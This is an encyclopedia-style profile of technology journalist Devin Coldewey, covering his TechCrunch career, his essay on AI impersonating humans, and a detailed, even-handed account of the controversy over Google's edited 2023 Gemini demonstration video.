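# Devin Coldewey: career and coverage of artificial intelligence

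## Career, outlets and the growing place of AI

Devin Coldewey is a Seattle-based writer and photographer with a long career at TechCrunch, an online publication that covers technology companies and startups. He has also written for MSNBC.com, NBC News and the camera site DPReview, and has appeared on radio and television. On his personal website, he lists his TechCrunch subjects as technology, science and space. He doesn't list artificial intelligence separately, but several of the stories listed below that description are about AI. His best-documented piece on the subject is a December 2023 report on a promotional video for Google's Gemini model.

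Accounts of Coldewey's career usually put his start at TechCrunch in the late 2000s, but he gives no year on his website. Michael Arrington and Keith Teare had launched the publication in June 2005, and it built a conference business, TechCrunch Disrupt, alongside its news reporting. AOL bought TechCrunch in 2010 for about $25 million. Verizon acquired AOL, including TechCrunch, in 2015, and the private equity firm Apollo bought Verizon's media holdings in 2021 and ran them under the name Yahoo. In March 2025, Yahoo sold TechCrunch to Regent, another private equity firm.

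Many experienced staff left around the time of that last sale. According to BusinessCloud, Mike Butcher, who had written for TechCrunch since 2007, told readers that Regent had acquired the publication and its US staff, but that he and his European colleagues had lost their jobs. Romain Dillet, a senior reporter in France, said that Regent had laid off most of the international team because it did not consider international startup coverage essential. Ingrid Lunden, Natasha Lomas and Paul Sawers also left that spring. TechCrunch's chairman, Michael Reinstein, denied that the publication was abandoning Europe.

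The reporters who left later covered subjects closer to Coldewey's own. Kyle Wiggers, the AI editor, left in June 2025 for a communications job, according to *AI editor Wiggers leaving TechCrunch* (Roush, 2025). Two more reporters left in October: Max Zeff, who covered AI and consumer news (Roush, 2025, *Zeff departs TechCrunch for new opportunity*), and Aria Alamalhodaei, who had covered space and defense for four years (Roush, 2025, *Alamalhodaei departs TechCrunch after four years*).

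None of these reports mentions Coldewey, and his present position is uncertain. On his website he writes that he "currently" works for TechCrunch, but the page is undated and its newest stories are from about May 2024, ten months before the sale to Regent. No news report of his leaving or taking another post has surfaced, which is weak evidence that he stayed, since the trade press does not report every departure. The European layoffs are also of little help in determining his position, because a Seattle writer would not have been in the group affected.

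### Cameras, and an argument about machines that pass for people

Coldewey's beat has included photography. In March 2023 he reported for TechCrunch on Amazon's decision to close DPReview, a Seattle-based photography site he had written for. DPReview began as a hobby site in 1998, and Amazon bought it in May 2007, according to GeekWire's *Amazon shutting down DPReview, a leading source of digital photography information*. Its general manager, Scott Everett, attributed the closure to the annual planning review in which Amazon was also cutting thousands of jobs.

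Coldewey's report was partly an appreciation of DPReview, and the technology writer Om Malik quoted it at length in *Amazon shuts down DPReview* (om.co, 2023). Coldewey praised the site's long, heavily tested reviews, in which "shortcuts simply were not taken", and its habit of giving minor camera models the same treatment as flagships. He said he had consulted its archive of reviews and specifications hundreds of times. He also wrote that there had never been a better time to buy a camera.

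Malik shared Coldewey's sadness but not his optimism. He pointed to industry figures showing sales of about 5.9 million camera bodies in 2022, against 63 million cameras of all kinds a decade earlier, and to an estimate that DPReview's monthly audience had fallen by nearly half in under two years. They disagreed less than it seems, because Coldewey's sentence was about what a buyer could get for the money, while Malik's numbers were about how many buyers remained. A shrinking industry can still make excellent cameras, though it may struggle to support a large independent site that reviews them. DPReview survived under a new owner, Gear Patrol.

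By the end of 2023, Coldewey was also writing opinion pieces about AI. His essay "Against pseudanthropy" proposes banning software from pseudanthropy, the impersonation of humans. A link-blog entry of the same title on jmason.ie, dated 22 December, reproduces the essay's central passage without naming him. In it, Coldewey argued that AI systems should carry "positive, unmistakable signals" of what they are. Otherwise, he warned, billions of people would unknowingly and without consent encounter machine-made media and conversation that they might have understood or acted on differently had they known its origin.

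Coldewey proposed that AI output be immediately recognizable to anyone, without an expert or a forensic examination. A watermark that only special software can detect would not meet this standard, nor would a notice buried in a company's terms of service. One of his suggested signals was that AI systems should speak only in rhyming couplets. The blogger at jmason.ie called the essay great but found this part "a bit silly". Rhyme does meet the standard, since a listener needs no equipment to hear it, but couplets would be a poor way to deliver medical instructions, for instance.

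### Six headlines from the spring of 2024

The list of recent stories on Coldewey's website has six headlines, four of them clearly about AI. The list gives no dates, but the events behind the headlines place it in about May 2024.

"OpenAI offers a peek behind the curtain of its AI's secret instructions" refers to the Model Spec, a document describing how OpenAI wanted its models to behave, which the company published in draft on 8 May 2024. The draft combined broad objectives, firm rules and default behaviors that developers or users could adjust. Much of it dealt with conflicts between instructions. For example, a company might build a tutoring program on an OpenAI model and tell the model to give students hints but never full solutions. If a student then asked the model to ignore that instruction and solve the problem, OpenAI wanted the model to keep following the company's instruction.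 Users ordinarily cannot see such developer instructions, so a document explaining their authority interested people outside the industry.

On the same day, the AI laboratory Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, a new version of its system for predicting the shapes of biological molecules. The previous version had become famous for predicting how a protein folds from the sequence of its amino acids. AlphaFold 3 could also predict how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up many drugs. The "free proteomics-as-a-service web app" in Coldewey's headline about the release was AlphaFold Server, a website where researchers could run predictions for non-commercial work without installing or operating the model themselves.

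The third AI story, "The Rabbit r1 shipped half-baked, but that's kind of the point", was about a $199 handheld device with a camera and a button for spoken requests. The startup Rabbit had promised that the r1's assistant would operate other companies' apps for its owner, but the device began shipping that spring with only a handful of services connected. The fourth was an installment of the TechCrunch column "This Week in AI" on how to compensate creators. Developers train generative models on enormous quantities of text and images, much of it the work of people they have neither asked nor paid.

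The remaining two headlines are harder to categorize or are not about AI. One credits Robert Kahn, who designed the internet's basic communication protocols with Vinton Cerf in the 1970s, with anticipating both cryptocurrency and AI. The other concerns Apple's "Crush" advertisement, in which a hydraulic press flattened musical instruments, paints and other creative tools to promote a thin new iPad.

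### Whether AI's share of his work grew

The dated pieces cover too short a period to show whether Coldewey moved toward AI as the industry did, though that is plausible. The six headlines in the 2024 list show a mix of subjects at one moment. The DPReview report, the Gemini report and the essay on pseudanthropy all appeared between March and December 2023, so together with the list they span little more than a year. That period also followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when AI was taking up more space across the technology press, and there is no comparable evidence of his coverage from the 2010s.

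A proper test of whether Coldewey covers AI more than he used to would be to count his AI articles by year, but the result would depend on which articles were included. Of the six headlines, four are about AI on a strict reading, and five if the Kahn story is included. The AlphaFold story is as much about biology as about AI, and the r1 story would once have counted as gadget coverage. A rising count could therefore reflect AI's spread into subjects Coldewey already covered rather than a change in his interests.

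The count would also need to be compared with his colleagues' output. Other TechCrunch reporters covered AI in these years, among them Wiggers, who joined as a senior reporter in March 2022 and later became AI editor. If the whole newsroom was writing more about AI, an increase in Coldewey's own coverage would be weak evidence of a change particular to him.

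## The dispute over Google's Gemini video

On 6 December 2023, Google announced Gemini, a family of multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of input, such as text and images. The smallest version, Nano, could run on a phone. Google added Pro to its chatbot, Bard, that week and planned to release Ultra, the most capable version, in 2024. The company was trying to catch up with OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT a year earlier.

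Alongside the announcement, Google released a video called "Hands-on with Gemini". It shows a person's hands drawing, moving objects and gesturing on one side of the screen and Gemini's responses on the other, while a human voice and a robotic one converse. Gemini seems to recognize a duck while the person is still drawing it, follow a ball of paper under shuffled cups, and identify a game of rock, paper, scissors. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, shared the video and wrote that the best way to understand Gemini's capabilities was "to see them in action", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* (2023).

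### How Google made the video

The conversation in the video never took place. Google's staff filmed the hands, took still frames from the footage and gave Gemini those frames with typed text. Gemini answered in text. The staff then shortened the answers, cut the waiting time and added the voices.

Google disclosed much of this itself. Alexander Chen's *How it's Made* (2023), a post for developers that Google published the same day, sets out some of the prompts (the text and images that staff gave the model). The clearest example is a geography game. In the video, the person lays down a world map and asks Gemini to come up with a game idea based on what it sees. Gemini appears to invent "guess the country", offers a clue about kangaroos and koalas, and confirms the answer when the person points at Australia.

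In Chen's account, the idea for the game came from the person, who typed a prompt asking Gemini to think of a country and give a clue specific enough to have only one correct answer. The prompt explained that the player would respond by pointing at a map. It also included a complete sample round, with a clue describing a huge island mostly covered in ice, a picture of a hand pointing at Canada labeled "incorrect", and another of a hand pointing at Greenland labeled "correct". Gemini produced the kangaroo clue only after receiving this example. When Chen supplied a picture of a hand pointing at Brazil, Gemini named the country and marked the guess wrong, and then marked Australia right.

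Gemini therefore wrote a usable clue, read two new pictures correctly and applied the rules. That is impressive, but Gemini did not invent the game, as the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* pointed out.

Other scenes depended on help that viewers did not see. For the cup trick, the prompt gave the ball's starting position as "empty, empty, ball" and showed two sample swaps with the updated positions written out. Gemini then worked out a third swap on its own. Chen acknowledged that it sometimes failed, particularly when the person swapped two empty cups. For rock, paper, scissors, Gemini described a picture of the fist alone as someone knocking on a wooden door. It named the game after Chen put all three hands in one image and added "Hint: it's a game." Gemini could not hear the squeak when the person squeezed a rubber duck, and the BBC reported that a typed sentence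 supplied that information.

### Olson's column and Coldewey's report

Anyone who followed the link to Chen's post could have learned most of this on the first day. According to TheWrap's *Google's Gemini Marketing Trick*, many developers were soon suspicious, and the video stayed on the front page of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, throughout 7 December.

When Parmy Olson, a columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, asked Google about the video, a spokesperson said the company had made it by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". Olson called the result "a feat in spin", because Google had seemed to suggest that a person could talk smoothly with Gemini while it watched and responded in real time. She also argued that Google was still behind OpenAI, since Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, by only a few percentage points on most tests, and ChatGPT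 Plus users could already reproduce many of the video's tricks. The BBC credited Bloomberg Opinion with reporting Google's admission first, and Tech.co's *Did Google Really Fake Its Hands-on Gemini AI Video?* named Olson as the first to report the discrepancy.

Google had already published the prompts, and Olson had obtained the confirmation. Coldewey's report for TechCrunch added a harsher judgment. In a summary carried by TipRanks, a financial news site, he called Google's most impressive Gemini demo "pretty much faked" and said it left users with less confidence in the company's technology or integrity.

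Those are separate charges, because a company can compromise its integrity by exaggerating a product that is still good. Much of the later disagreement was about whether it was fair to call the video "faked" when the answers in it came from the model.

### Google's defense

Oriol Vinyals, who co-led Gemini, defended the video, writing that all its prompts and outputs were real, though shortened. He said it illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like" and that Google had made it to inspire developers. On 11 December, Sissie Hsiao, Google's vice president in charge of Google Assistant and Bard, went further at a Fortune conference. "The video is completely real," she said, as Robison (2023) reported in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*. She also said that the prompts and responses were real and that Google had said it shortened parts.

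This defense has some substance, because Gemini's task in most scenes was to interpret pictures and reason about them, and it did so. Transcribing speech and extracting frames from video are separate jobs that other software could do. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article argued that leaving out those jobs looked more like a way to make the demo reliable than a major change to what the model did.

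Vinyals also offered as evidence a second video, in which he gave Gemini images and typed prompts in a developer tool and got similar answers. According to The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023), this showed that Gemini had the underlying abilities, although the demonstration still did not use live speech and video. TheWrap reported that some of the short prompts in the follow-up worked just as well as the longer ones in Chen's post, which weakens the suspicion that Gemini could succeed only with extensive coaching. Chen's openness about the cup trick also counts in Google's favor, since a company trying to hide the model's limits would have had little reason to publish them.

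### Staged, but not false

Several writers accepted part of each side's case. The technology site OSnews called the video "definitely a bit staged" but not "faked". Tom's Guide's *Google called out for making Gemini Ultra AI seem more impressive* described it as more a marketing exercise than a technical demonstration, but said the responses were real. Android Authority's *Google's Gemini AI is impressive, but that viral demo isn't completely real* (2023) noted that Google had never called it a live demo and that companies edit their demos more often than people think.

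Pixel Envy's *Google's Tricky Gemini Demo* concluded that Google had not lied, if one read its opening text literally, but had not been fully honest either. The blogger said he would have been just as amazed by a real-time demonstration with stills followed by the polished version, but wrote, "Instead, I feel cheated."

### Whether real outputs make an honest demo

Some of Google's edits changed the video's meaning more than others. Cutting the delays is the easiest edit to defend. Android Authority reported that Gemini took about four to five seconds to reply in Vinyals's follow-up, and a viewer who knew that would probably have thought the product slower but no less clever.

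The voices and moving pictures made a bigger difference because they implied that Gemini could listen to someone, follow events as they happened, notice changes and judge when to speak. Still frames and typed prompts do not test those abilities. In the duck scene, for instance, a person had to decide which stage of the drawing to give the model. Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, told Bloomberg that this demonstration was still at the research stage.

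Changing the prompts is even harder to defend, and Hsiao's claim looks weakest for the map game. In the video, the speaker asks Gemini to invent a game, whereas the prompt in Chen's post supplies one. This changes the task, which shortening a prompt would not do. The BBC reported that the voiceover came directly from the written prompts, which is hard to reconcile with its own description of this scene. Google may also have tried the short request and got the same game, since Chen described only "some of the prompting approaches" behind the video. But Google has not published such an exchange, and accounts of Vinyals's follow-up do not mention the map game.

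Google also chose which successes to include. It said the video showed "some of our favorite interactions", and the trade magazine Assembly reported that researchers had edited together successful responses. Every demo reel does this to some extent. The video is evidence that Gemini could do these things at least once, but viewers could not tell how often it failed. They also could not try Ultra, which Olson thought was probably the version shown.

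Coldewey's word "faked" is ambiguous. It could mean that the interaction on screen never happened, which Google's own statement confirms. It could also mean that Google wrote Gemini's answers, but nothing supports that, and Vinyals's follow-up is evidence against it. "Pretty much" leaves room for the first meaning, but a reader who saw only the phrase could easily assume the second.

His point about lost confidence is plausible, though the evidence is anecdotal and no one appears to have surveyed users. Developers complained that the video had fooled them. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg and The Information, reported that some Google employees also criticized it, and one said it gave an unrealistic picture of how easy it was to get impressive results. Someone who had believed the video had good reason to lower their opinion of Gemini, but only to about the level of GPT-4, which the BBC considered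 very similar in capability.

### Whether Google disclosed enough

Google disclosed its methods, but viewers had to look in several places to learn them. The law firm Kelley Drye later described where the notices were, and Pixel Envy quoted the text that opens the video.

| Place | What a viewer could learn there |
|---|---|
| Text at the start of the video | Google had tested Gemini by "showing it a series of images", and had shortened the sequences |
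| YouTube description, below the "more" button | Google had reduced latency, the delay before each response, and shortened the outputs |
| Blog post linked from the description | Google had used still images and typed prompts, some of them with hints and worked examples |

The most important edits were thus the hardest for a viewer to find out about. The description's wording, "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity", is accurate but suggests a real conversation that Google had sped up, which is how the Pixel Envy blogger understood it. The phrase about a series of images is closer to the truth, but moving footage and a spoken conversation followed it, and few people would have taken it as a correction of what they were about to see. SiliconANGLE's *Google draws criticism for demo video* (2023) observed that a person who watched without opening the description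 could not necessarily tell how much help Gemini had received.

Pichai's post weakens Google's best defense, which is that it made the video for developers, who could be expected to read a technical post. He recommended the video to people asking what Gemini was, and did not mention the editing. Developers were also among the angriest viewers. Grady Booch, a software engineer at IBM, replied to Vinyals that Google "should have made this abundantly clear".

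The National Advertising Division, an American advertising watchdog within the nonprofit BBB National Programs, later asked whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video, and how quickly. Google agreed to unlist the standalone video, so it would no longer appear in search results, and to keep it available alongside the explanatory post. The division did not rule on the merits, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024).

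The division did not find that Google deceived anyone, and companies often settle such inquiries because it is easier than contesting them. Kelley Drye reported that the division was not concerned that people would be misled if they saw the video together with the post. On that view, Chen's explanation was adequate, and the problem was that most viewers never saw it.

### Live speech and video since then

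Gemini can now hold the kind of conversation that Google staged in 2023. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* describes a developer service that takes in continuous audio and video and replies in speech. On 2 December 2026, Google introduced a new model for such conversations, Gemini 4 Live. *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) lists faster audio and "proactive video" among the improvements. The model is available in the Gemini app and in Search, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times* (McNeal, 2026). *Google Launches Gemini 4 Live With Faster Voice Responses and Live Translation* (Levytam, 2026) reports that it began speaking after 0.39 seconds in Google's tests. That figure measures the wait for the first sound, so it is not directly comparable with the four to five seconds Gemini took to return text in 2023.

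If the video was a sketch of what products "could look like", as Vinyals said, it was a good forecast. Whether it was fair depends on what Google led people to believe about the model it had in December 2023. Later versions cannot change that, and the original outputs would still have been real if Google had never built those versions.

Google's *Live API capabilities guide* instructed developers to send live video as individual images, at most one per second. A live system can therefore work from stills too, so their use in the Gemini video isn't decisive either. But a live system receives images at a set rate, whatever they show, while in 2023 Google's staff could choose the frames, knew the answers and could add a hint.
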